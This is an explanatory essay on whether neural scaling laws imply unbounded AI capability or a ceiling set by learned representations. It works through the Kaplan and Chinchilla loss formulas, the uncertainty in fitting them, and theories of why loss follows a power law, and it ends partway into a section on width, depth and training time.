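# Do AI scaling laws imply unbounded capability, or do learned representations set a ceiling?

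## The question, the terms and the argument for a ceiling

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its average error at this task, the loss, falls in a regular pattern as developers enlarge the model and train it on more text. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that pattern. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the usual picture, in which loss plotted against model size, data or computing power (compute) follows a straight line on logarithmic axes.

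People have drawn two opposite conclusions from that line. One is that capability, meaning what a model can do on tasks, will keep rising as long as someone pays for the growth. Altman (2025), the head of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in his essay "Three Observations" that it appears one can "spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". The other is that a model can only build on the representation of its subject that it starts from, so growth in everything built on that representation runs into a limit fixed at the start. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on an AI news site, describes researchers who believe that the structure of language models can never represent the world as humans do. The article also concedes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

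Neither conclusion follows from the line alone. To see what each one adds, it helps to know what happens inside a model.

### One sentence through a model

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) explains next-word prediction using the fragment "the cat jumped on the". A tokenizer, which developers normally finalize before training, cuts the text into tokens. This fragment would probably become five tokens, one per word; a rare word would be split into several. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model uses that number to look up a row in a table. The row is the token's embedding vector, a list of numbers with thousands of entries in a large model. The length of the list is the model's width.

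The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the depth. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from the vectors of earlier tokens into each vector, and a small network then transforms every vector separately. The last "the" enters as the same row of the table whatever the sentence, but many layers later its vector holds information about cats, jumping and the places where a cat might land. That pattern of numbers is a representation. A feature is a single property within it, typically a direction in the space of possible vectors, and is learned rather than written in by hand.

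The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the table and the layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. The count grows roughly with the depth times the square of the width, so doubling the width and cutting the depth to a quarter leaves the total about the same, as *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (2024) shows. A larger model can therefore be wider or deeper, and the two may have different limits.

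At the end, the model converts the last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If the training text continues with "table" and the model gave "table" a probability of 0.25, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5, the loss would be 0.69. The average loss over many tokens is the cross-entropy. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered it. The average cannot reach zero because the same text can continue in more than one way, for example with "sofa" instead of "table".

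This long first stage of learning is pretraining. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards successful outputs, such as a program that passes its tests, rather than accurate prediction of text. Developers then freeze the parameters and release the model. The familiar scaling laws describe only pretraining. OpenAI has published loss figures for its base models, which are the models before any later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi finds little difference in loss between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from training after pretraining. Differences in tokenizers and data make such comparisons rough, but an argument for or against a ceiling that relies on the loss curve alone considers only part of the training process.

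### The argument in four steps

The case for a ceiling runs as follows.

1. Later processing can use only what the first representation supplies.
2. That representation omits or distorts something that a capability needs.
3. Scaling enlarges what comes after the first representation without repairing the omission.
4. Therefore, as scale grows, that capability approaches a limit.

This form of the argument is a reconstruction that joins claims different writers make separately. The closest published version is krikke's essay *Whose Consciousness Would It Be?*, which distinguishes sampling the world (deciding what to record, how often and in what form) from scaling a model. Sampling comes first, and scaling "cannot recover distinctions that were never recorded in the first place". That covers the first three steps fairly well. But krikke is writing about machine consciousness, and accepts that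 machines may one day convince everyone who tests them, which would not be much of a ceiling on capability.

In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) approaches the question through model design. Current models repeat one kind of layer many times. Seol argues that adding more copies improves the functions this layer suits but doesn't supply computational forms it lacks, such as the gating of actions. Seol calls the result a scaling asymptote, but says that it "is not the point where larger models stop improving". So this argument also lacks step 4, or at least includes only a much weaker form of it.

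Premise 1 is supported by the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that no operation on a signal can add information about the signal's source. If two different inputs produce the same first representation, no later layer can distinguish them. But a trained model also has information in its parameters. When a typing error destroys part of a word, for example, the model can usually restore it from context and what it learned in training. The premise therefore holds strictly only for information that the model cannot infer from the rest of the input or from its parameters.

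Premise 2 is easy to establish in general, because every representation omits something, but it is hard to show that a particular task needs what was omitted. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) shows that the information lost at the input determines exactly how much the best achievable loss rises. It also shows that a transformation can keep what one target requires and discard what another requires. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) gives an example of the premise as a provisional "candidate constraint", which is that language models operate on fragments of words whereas human thought operates on structured concepts. This describes the units that go into the model and does not establish what its vectors represent many layers later. Abstraction also does not have to discard detail, since the experiments in *Readout Representation* (2025) recovered fine-grained input from broad regions of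 a network's feature space.

That leaves premise 3, and Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, a theoretical preprint, gives it a mathematical form. Break the thing to be learned into independent components, and let each one's weight be the error that remains if a system leaves it out. Let S be the set of components that a given architecture can represent. Then:

remaining error = weight of the components outside S + weight of the components inside S not yet learned

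As the model grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same, so the floor is exactly the part of the target that lies outside S. But S is defined to include every component that becomes available as the model grows, so Wang proves only that a permanent omission leaves a permanent error. The proof does not establish whether a particular omission is permanent, which is the point in dispute.

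### Three readings of "first"

"First representation" can mean first in the signal path, first in training, or first as a medium for describing the world. Each meaning turns premise 3 into a different claim, which needs a different kind of evidence.

The input comes first in the signal path. For a language model, it consists of the tokens and their embedding vectors. Particle physics offers a clean measurement of how much a poor input limits a model, even with unlimited data. To identify which particle had produced a jet, the spray of debris from a collision, Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, trained networks of the type that language models use. The input covered 40 debris particles per jet. In the limit of unlimited data, the fitted loss levelled off at 0.74 with three measurements per particle and at 0.33 with 21. The exponent, which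 governs how fast extra data reduces the loss, barely changed (0.21 against 0.23).

Premise 3 held in that experiment because the physicists withheld the columns at every scale. It fits a language model less neatly because, although the tokenizer stays fixed, training shapes the embedding table, and the table grows with the model's width. Defending the ceiling on this reading requires showing that the tokenizer destroys information that neither context nor training can restore.

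"First in training" means whatever the model learns early. Wang's example is a system that has acquired the first, second, fourth and sixth most valuable components of a task but skipped the third. In Wang's model such gaps affect only speed, because the learner eventually acquires everything in S. In one of the worked cases, the error above the floor shrinks with an exponent of 0.60 for a learner that takes the components in order of value, and an exponent as low as 0.15 for one that leaves early gaps open. Halving that error then takes about three times the budget for the first learner and about a hundred times for the second. An observer with a finite budget could easily mistake the slower curve for a ceiling.

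Training order sets a real ceiling only if early learning blocks later learning, so premise 3 has to include that claim. Wang's exact model holds S fixed, which rules out such blocking by assumption. Some evidence points against blocking. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), the error in a model's internal representations fell smoothly alongside its prediction error over roughly the first 30 million training steps. This is suggestive at most, because the finding is a correlation and the experiments did not vary the number of layers or dimensions.

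The first representation is the medium, text itself. Transformer gives the example that language models have absorbed the books on driving and still cannot drive a car, while a Florida teenager can after 50 supervised hours. Kelly argues for a "Grounding Ceiling" of this sort in *Statistical Structure Failure of Pointing*, claiming that compressing text preserves its recurring patterns but loses the link between a statement and the evidence it came from. Under premise 3, the missing part could not be inferred from what people did write down, however much writing there was and however large the model. This is a strong claim, but it applies only to text. A builder who adds cameras or a robot's sensors has changed the medium, and krikke accepts that richer sensors would deepen a system's contact with the world.

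### What "unbounded" might mean

The optimistic conclusion is also ambiguous. "Unbounded" may mean that loss keeps falling forever. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because loss can keep falling without ever going below a fixed limit, just as the sequence 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on never goes below 1. Scaling formulas usually include such a limit.

It may mean instead that for every task there is some scale at which the model succeeds. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, uses the term "scale ceiling" for the line between capabilities that scaling alone would deliver and those it would not. It lists as unsolved the problem of telling which side a capability falls on. Falling loss does not guarantee that a model will eventually succeed at a task. In *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning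 at Billion-Scale Capacity* (2026), the pretraining loss of encoders, networks that summarise users' recorded behaviour, kept falling as they grew on a fixed body of data. Their accuracy on later tasks rose between 50 million and 200 million parameters but hardly changed at 400 million.

Unbounded capability may also mean that whatever level a model reaches, a larger one goes higher. Altman seems to have this in mind when he writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources put into it. A logarithm has no maximum, although each equal gain requires multiplying the total resources by the same factor. The scaling laws he cites in support describe prediction error, so applying them to intelligence requires a separate argument.

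The ceiling argument contradicts only the claim that scaling will eventually let models do every task. A person could accept all four steps for driving and still expect models to outdo every living mathematician. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that the optimists' prediction that "loss will keep falling" is testable, but their prediction that "new abilities will emerge" is not, because nobody says in advance which abilities or when. The same objection applies to anyone who predicts a ceiling without naming the capability it limits.

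### Which limit, and a limit on what

A curve can flatten because of a resource limit or a structural ceiling, and the flattening alone is not enough to tell which. A resource limit is a shortage of data, compute, money or power, and more of the scarce resource would lift it. For example, CeSIA's *Scaling*, a textbook chapter from an AI safety centre, cites a 2024 forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. A structural ceiling remains however much a stated resource grows, as long as the design stays the same. The jet experiments showed both. For any fixed number of jets, all models above a certain size ended at about the same loss, and extra parameters did not help without more jets. For the three-measurement input, the fitted loss stayed at or above 0.74 even with infinitely many jets.

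The argument also concerns a single model, but people increasingly use models inside systems that add tools, search and stored memory. In *Interaction Scaling*, Li and Shi (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 15 hard programming tasks under an equal budget of tokens. Gains from longer reasoning levelled off. Drawing many attempts and keeping the best also levelled off, at 86.7 per cent, even though the true tests were used to select the best attempt. When the model instead saw the results of running its code and revised it, it solved every task in all three repetitions. Fifteen tasks is a small set, and Li and Shi acknowledge that their theoretical argument limits information, not the quality of the result. Still, the pattern fits premise 1, because reasoning and resampling draw on the same frozen parameters and prompt, while a failed test gives the model new information.

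Running more copies of a model is different from giving it more information. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam interprets the available experiments as showing that agents working in parallel add far more speed than ability on harder problems. Tools can supply facts that the model lacked, such as test or search results, but they do not entirely bypass the first representation, because a language model receives these results as text, split by the same tokenizer into the same kind of tokens.

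## What a scaling law says and the floor it contains

Researchers measure scaling laws in much the same way. They fix a recipe: an architecture, a mixture of training text and the settings of the training algorithm. They use it to train a series of models of increasing size and measure each model's loss on text it has not seen. Then they choose a formula with a few unknown constants, use a program to search for the values that best fit the measured losses, and use the fitted formula to predict the loss of a model far larger than any in the series. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call the series a scaling ladder and note that it often supplies only a few dozen data points.

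The constants in a scaling law depend on the training recipe. For instance, a different tokenizer changes the average loss per token even when the model predicts the text equally well, so a loss of 1.9 in one series of models may not mean the same as 1.9 in another.

### Two laws that disagreed

The law that made the subject famous had no floor. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the architecture behind nearly all language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When data and training time were ample, the loss followed

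L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out the embedding table. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95. At 88 trillion parameters the formula gives a loss of 1, and beyond that it continues towards zero.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data, but they wrote that the trends "must eventually level off" because nobody can predict text perfectly, and they guessed where this would happen. They advised developers with growing compute budgets to use most of the added compute for larger models and little for extra text. If a developer follows this advice far enough, their law for compute predicts a lower loss than their law for data allows with so little text. The two predictions cross at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, though they warned that these values could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. They conjectured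 that 1.7 was roughly the entropy of language per token, which is the average loss of a predictor that knows the true probability of every continuation.

The crossing depended on how slowly the recipe added text, and two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind disputed that part of the recipe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Under Kaplan's law, the best use of ten times the compute was a model 5.5 times larger trained on 1.8 times as much text. Under the new fits, it was to increase both equally, by a factor of about 3.2. To test this, the group trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion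 tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0 per cent.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement between the two laws to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, which normally shrinks during a run. Kaplan's group used a schedule of one length for every model and measured some losses partway through, while the adjustments were still large. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length, which distorted the estimate of how much additional text helped. Most of the 2020 models were also small, many of them below 100 million parameters.

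*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) summarises two re-examinations of the discrepancy, neither of which relies on the Chinchilla group's explanation. One attributed it to the compute used in the last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training and the tuning of the optimizer at each model size. The other traced much of it to leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) derives both laws as solutions to the same optimization problem under different bottlenecks, which would make them compatible in theory. Still, developers who had followed the older advice had allocated their compute poorly, even though the lines it was based on were straight over more than six orders of magnitude.

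*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested Chinchilla's recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter against various perturbations and confirmed it. The rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but developers often have other aims. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts GPT-3 at about 1.7 tokens per parameter and Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at about 1,875. Training a small model on far more tokens than the rule recommends costs more than training a larger model to the same loss, but the small model is cheaper to run.

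### The formula and a worked example

The Chinchilla formula has a term for each source of error:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the loss added because the model is finite. A sets the size of this term, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the corresponding term for training on a finite amount of text. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even if N and D were infinite. Compute has no separate term because N and D determine it, at roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

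The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the parameter penalty is 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 0.08, and the data penalty is 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.16. Adding 1.69 gives a loss of 1.94.

If the model grows without limit while the text stays the same, the parameter penalty disappears and the loss falls to 1.85, but no further. Ten times as many parameters combined with ten times as much text would give 1.81. The original 70-billion-parameter model, given ten times the text, would reach 1.86, almost as low as the infinite model. So the law that optimists cite already caps what parameters alone can achieve. In *First principles on AI scaling*, a blog post from before GPT-4's release, dynomight used the same formula to estimate that limited data caused over 80 per cent of GPT-3's reducible loss, the part above E.

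That cap is a resource limit because more text raises it. Only E stays constant no matter how much of every resource the developer adds, and E is hard to measure.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The published constants fitted these points badly for two reasons. The Chinchilla paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made it stop before reaching the best fit. The Chinchilla group confirmed the second cause. The re-fit gave E = 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. It also resolved an inconsistency in the original results. The original constants implied about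 70 tokens per parameter, while the group's other two methods gave about 20, which was also the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

| Case | Loss, constants of 2022 | Loss, re-fit of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Infinite parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Infinite parameters and tokens (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |

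Under the original constants, growth beyond Chinchilla could lower the loss by at most 0.25. The correction raised the floor by 0.13, about half of that, using the same formula and data from the same experiments. Under both sets of constants, adding parameters alone can lower the loss only so far, but how much further the loss can fall overall is much less certain.

### What the floor contains

Hoffmann and colleagues write that the floor, E, "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". If so, it is a property of language, and no predictor could go below it. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, claims only that the floor contains at least the entropy. The difference matters for the ceiling argument because, if the floor is higher than the entropy, a different predictor might go below it.

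Cross-entropy is the sum of two quantities, the entropy of the text and the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Scaling reduces the mismatch. If a recipe has a defect that scaling never repairs, the resulting mismatch stays constant along the whole ladder, and the fitting program has nowhere to put it except in the constant:

E = entropy of the text + error that no model in the tested family removes

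Take "the cat jumped on the" again, and suppose it continues with "table" half the time and "sofa" half the time. If the choice is random, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, and no predictor can do better. Now suppose instead that a sentence 2,000 tokens earlier always settles the choice, but the models read only the latest 1,024 tokens, as most of Kaplan's did. A reader with all the preceding text could predict the word perfectly, so the entropy is zero. But the loss of every model in the family, however large, would still level off at 0.69, and the loss curve would be identical to the one for the random choice.

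A structural ceiling of the kind premise 3 describes would therefore be part of E, where it would look like randomness in the text. Wang's "weight of the components outside S" is the same quantity. Fitting the curve more accurately would not separate the ceiling from the randomness, because the losses contain only their sum.

One way to tell the difference is to train a different family of models on the same text. If the floor falls, the old floor contained error that a different design could remove. The particle-physics experiments described earlier ran a similar test by changing the input, and the floor fell by more than half. If the floor stays where it was, the test shows little, because both families may share the same defect. The comparison also needs a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer, such as bits per byte of text, which Hoffmann and colleagues used to compare Chinchilla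 with Gopher.

An independent estimate of the entropy of text would also help, but the fits do not provide one. The closeness of Kaplan's conjectured 1.7 to Chinchilla's 1.69 does not confirm either number, because the two came from different texts and tokenizers, and the second has since been re-estimated at 1.82.

### How far a fit can be trusted

A finite set of points never determines how a curve continues, and recent work shows how much the possible continuations of a scaling curve can differ.

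Mlodozeniec and Frei used the standard method to fit the Chinchilla formula to four ladders from the literature, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and the Llama 3 ladder. They then searched for other constants that matched the measured losses at least as well, and selected those that gave the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest training compute. Depending on the ladder, these extreme fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Some of this spread comes from poor optimization, since the errors of the standard fits were 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum. But better optimization does not always remove the spread. On an artificial ladder, two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible one still disagreed by a factor of about 75.

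All of those fits assume that the formula is right. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, replace it with a more flexible one that allows breaks, where the slope changes on logarithmic axes, and has separate terms for overfitting and badly chosen training settings. They fitted each formula to some of the runs and tested it on held-out runs. On the Chinchilla group's training data, the new formula's typical error was about 0.4 per cent, against 1.7 per cent for the three-term formula. The new formula was the most accurate of those compared on eight of nine language tasks.

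The scaling law from Caballero and colleagues includes a constant floor, which they define as the limit that remains when every varied quantity is at its best value. They give irreducible entropy as an example. Anything held fixed across the training runs, such as the tokenizer, can also add error to that constant.

They also looked for the limit of prediction using sparse parity, a puzzle in which the answer depends on 4 of 40 input bits and the learner has to discover which ones. Networks make no visible progress on it for the first few hundred training steps and then improve. The flexible formula extrapolated across that change only when some of the fitted points lay close enough to it, even in a simulation without noise. Even perfect measurements may therefore not be enough to predict a distant break. This leaves open both that performance will plateau beyond the measured range and that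 a present plateau will end.

Small signs already suggest that the simple power laws are approximations. Hoffmann and colleagues found some curvature in the relation between compute and the best model size at their highest compute budgets, and concluded that they might still be overestimating how large a model should be.

Scaling laws have nonetheless made successful predictions, and the main example is GPT-4. According to Liu's account of the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI fitted a power law to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the law accurately predicted GPT-4's loss. Chinchilla was a similar success, though its team had only two comparable runs at that scale.

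Forecasts can be this good even though the fits are so ambiguous, partly because loss changes slowly near the floor. With the 2022 constants, giving Chinchilla ten times the parameters and ten times the text would take 100 times the compute and lower its loss from 1.94 to 1.81, or by about 6 per cent. A forecast can therefore be within a few per cent of the right loss and still be wrong by a large factor about the compute needed to reach a particular loss. The GPT-4 result is strong evidence against a break within the four orders of magnitude it covered, but it does not locate the floor or show that the trend will hold for the next four. dynomight extended the Chinchilla law from about 10²² operations, where researchers had checked it, to 10³¹, and rightly called this a huge jump.

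### New text or more steps

The equal-growth rule requires very large amounts of data. The Chinchilla group projects that a model with a trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens for the best use of compute, and one with 10 trillion parameters needs about 216 trillion. If public text runs out around 2030, as the forecast cited by CeSIA suggests, D stops growing and the loss flattens at E + B/D^β, which is a resource limit rather than a structural ceiling.

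Liu argues, from a theory of why loss follows a power law, that loss falls because of extra training steps rather than new text. The Chinchilla runs used less than one full pass through their data, so every extra step also brought new tokens, and the fit could not separate the two effects. If Liu is right, once a dataset is large, varied and clean enough, developers can keep lowering the loss by training for longer on the same text.

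Experiments with repeated text are evidence against the simplest version of that claim. In a 2023 formula that Caballero and colleagues restate and test, each pass through the same tokens adds less than the last, so endless repetition is equivalent to only a fixed multiple of the dataset. Their own formula has an overfitting term, so extra passes can raise the loss. When extrapolated on runs with repeated data, it had a typical error of about 0.8 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for the older formula. Liu's condition that the dataset must already be diverse enough may explain the conflict, but the theory includes no estimate of how much text that takes.

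## Why loss follows a power law, and where each explanation says it stops

Very different curves can fit the same measured losses, so better fitting alone won't show how loss behaves at larger scales. A theory of why loss follows a power law might, because it would include the condition the pattern depends on, and therefore where the pattern should end. A good theory has to explain why the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as a fixed power of model size, and why that power is so small (0.34 in the original Chinchilla fit).

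### Cutting a surface into smaller cells

The oldest of the four theories discussed here is geometric. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the idea that real data vary in far fewer ways than their format allows. A photograph may have a million pixels, but photographs of one face differ mainly in angle, lighting and expression, so they lie on a surface with few dimensions, called a manifold, within the space of possible images. In this theory, a network maps its input onto such a surface, keeping only what matters for its task, and uses extra parameters to divide the surface into smaller cells.

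The exponent follows from counting cells. Covering a surface of d dimensions with cells of side s takes about N = s^−d cells, and the theory assumes that each cell costs a fixed number of parameters. If the network fits a flat approximation inside each cell, its error there is proportional to s², and the squared error to s⁴. Replacing s with N^(−1/d) gives

loss above the floor ∝ N^(−4/d)

On a two-dimensional surface, halving the side of every cell takes four times as many cells and cuts this loss by a factor of 16. In ten dimensions, the same reduction takes 1,024 times as many cells.

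Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training "student" networks to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks whose output depended on 2 to 19 inputs. They measured the exponent by comparing students of different sizes, and separately estimated the dimension from the distances between neighbouring vectors in each student's last hidden layer. Four divided by the exponent came out close to the estimated dimension. In a more demanding test, the teacher added a function of three inputs to a separate function of six. The exponent matched the six-input part alone, as predicted if the student learns the two parts independently.

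Language fits the theory much less well. The exponent of 0.076 from the 2020 scaling law, which Kaplan also worked on, implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Within a single passage of text they found only about 7, so one number may not describe the surface. Their method is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions. They point out that 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent, because a network can learn a function with simple structure faster than the bound requires. The 2020 exponent satisfies this bound, as does the later Chinchilla exponent of 0.34, which came from a fit that allowed for a floor. But the Chinchilla exponent implies only about 12 dimensions, even further from the measured value.

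The theory is better at explaining why the pattern lasts so long. At 53 dimensions, halving the side of each cell would take about nine quadrillion times as many parameters. Making the model 100,000 times larger would shrink each side by only about a fifth, so the network would still be far from resolving the surface completely.

Sharma and Kaplan expect the power law to end when the model overfits a limited dataset or when the loss reaches the entropy of the data. They suggest it could also end if the surface is slightly thick, like a pancake, because beyond some size a model could then improve only by resolving an extra dimension. In their experiments with student networks of different sizes, the estimated dimension rose by only about 10 per cent from the smallest network to the largest, which suggests that larger networks mostly refined the same representation. If that representation left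 out a property completely, refining it would not restore the property. A model could still learn a thin extra dimension, although this would take a lot of compute.

### A long tail of variation

The second theory concerns how the variation in a dataset is distributed. If each example is a list of numbers, there is a direction in which the examples vary most, then a direction that accounts for the largest share of the remaining variation, and so on. The variances along these directions, listed from largest to smallest, are the spectrum of the data. In many natural datasets the variance falls as a power of the rank, so a few directions account for much of the variation and the rest is spread over a very long tail.

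Suppose the variance along direction j is 1/j² and a model with N features captures the N directions with the most variance. The variance it misses is the sum of the remaining terms, which is about 0.095 after 10 directions and 0.010 after 100, so ten times as many features leave about a tenth of the error. In general, the loss exponent is the spectrum's exponent minus one. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 would therefore require variances that fall as rank to the power −1.34.

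*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) builds this idea into a model whose loss can be calculated exactly. The data come from a set of hidden features, the latent space, with a power-law spectrum. A network turns the inputs into N features and learns from T examples. The loss falls as a power of whichever of N and T is limiting, and it levels off when the other becomes the limit, as it does in real experiments. Increasing N and T in equal proportion works best, which agrees with the Chinchilla result. Data made of independent random numbers with equal variance produce no scaling law.

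Raw inputs have a limited number of directions, but a network's nonlinear operations combine them to create more, and in this model the variances of the new directions extend the power law. Maloney and colleagues think this may be an important reason why transformers scale so well, though they did not investigate it.

Their law holds only while the latent space is much larger than both N and T. Once either exceeds it, the model's performance plateaus because the data's power law ends. No language-model experiment had shown this when they published, and they did not know how large the latent space of text might be. This plateau comes from the limited structure of the data source, whereas the ceiling in premise 3 comes from the model's inability to represent structure that exists.

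### Skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar explanation based on skills instead of directions. It proposes that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, called quanta, which might include closing a bracket or recalling a particular fact. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) restates the proposal as three hypotheses: networks learn discrete computations, they learn the more useful ones first, and how often they use each one falls as a power of its place in that order.

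Suppose the frequency of skill k is proportional to k^−(1+a), and the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, N. By the same sum as in the spectrum theory, the loss from the skills it lacks then falls as N^−a. The exponent for data is a/(1+a) instead, because the model needs a minimum number of examples of each skill and has to read more text to find enough examples of a rare one. If a is 0.34, the exponent for data should be about 0.25.

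The original Chinchilla data exponent was 0.28, fairly close to the theory's prediction. But the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues gave 0.366 for data and 0.348 for parameters, and the theory cannot explain a data exponent that large. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the quanta model predicts the size exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. An alternative in the same paper, the Domino model, makes these two exponents equal, which looks more like the published laws.

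The theory explains how abrupt learning can produce a smooth curve. A model may learn one skill suddenly, but the average loss combines a huge number of skills learned at different times. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted scaling on artificial datasets. For language models, they used gradients, the signals that adjust the parameters during training, to sort predictions into skills automatically. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly followed the power law the theory requires. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that Kangaslahti and colleagues more recently split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

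On this theory, improvement ends when the model has learned every skill in the data, or earlier if the data contain too few examples of the rare ones. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to repeated text. Repeating a corpus adds no new rare skills, so the limit on how many skills a model of any size can learn is still a resource, the amount of unique text. If that is right, extra training steps cannot fully replace new text, contrary to the simplest reading of Liu's claim in the previous section.

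Word frequencies raise a harder problem. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. That makes both a and the predicted exponent for model size zero. *Physics of Skill Learning* acknowledges that the quanta and Domino models both clearly disagree with observation in this case.

### More features than dimensions

The spectrum and skill theories both assume that a model of limited size stores the most important items and omits the rest. Superposition lets a model store more items than it has dimensions, with some interference between them.

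A model with two dimensions and three features, A, B and C, could give A and B an axis each and drop C. Or it could represent all three as arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. To encode an input, the model adds the arrows of the features that are present. To read a feature back, it measures how far the sum extends in the direction of that feature's arrow.

| Features present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
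|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, setting negative readings to zero recovers the input perfectly. When A and B are both present, the model detects both, but at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel, so the model cannot distinguish this input from an empty one. Superposition therefore works well only when few features occur together. Text seems to suit superposition, because only a few of the things a text could mention matter for predicting any one word.

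The amount of interference depends on how much the arrows overlap. For n features in m dimensions, with n at least as large as m, the smallest possible average of the squared overlaps is

(n − m) / (m × (n − 1))

This gives 0.25 for the three arrows. When n is far larger than m, the result is close to 1/m, which is also the average for arrows pointing in random directions. Doubling the width then halves the interference.

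Liu, Liu and Gore, in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), argue that this geometry causes the scaling law for width. They trained a small network to compress a long list of features into m numbers and restore it, using weight decay to control the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the exponent of the loss was the exponent of the feature frequencies minus one, as in the spectrum theory. With strong superposition, it was close to 1 across a range of frequency patterns, and depended on the data again only when the frequencies were very uneven.

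They then examined four families of language models (OPT, Qwen, GPT-2 and Pythia) on four collections of text, and found that loss fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. If tokens are the features and their frequencies follow Zipf's law, a model without superposition should have an exponent near zero. The measurement therefore favours superposition, but Liu and colleagues call the match between features and tokens naive. They also have not solved the small network rigorously, and did not study in detail why language models use superposition so heavily.

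The width law should end when a model has enough dimensions to give every feature its own. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* treats tokens as the features and places that point where the width equals the vocabulary size, or perhaps later. The smallest GPT-2 is far below it, with a width of 768 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In the overlap formula, the overlap is zero when the width m equals the number of features n. This part of the loss would then disappear, and further width would bring no gain because there would be no interference left to remove.

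A model can store more concepts than it has dimensions. A forum post, *how much superposition is there*, estimates that 10 trillion concepts in 8,192 dimensions would interfere with one another far less than 100,000 concepts in 768. Width seems to limit how cleanly a model can separate concepts much more than how many it can store.

### Width, depth and training time

Yizhou Liu, the first author of the superposition paper, has since combined its result with two other mechanisms. The *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* by Liu gives the formula

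L = a/width + b/depth + c/time^(1/3) + L₀

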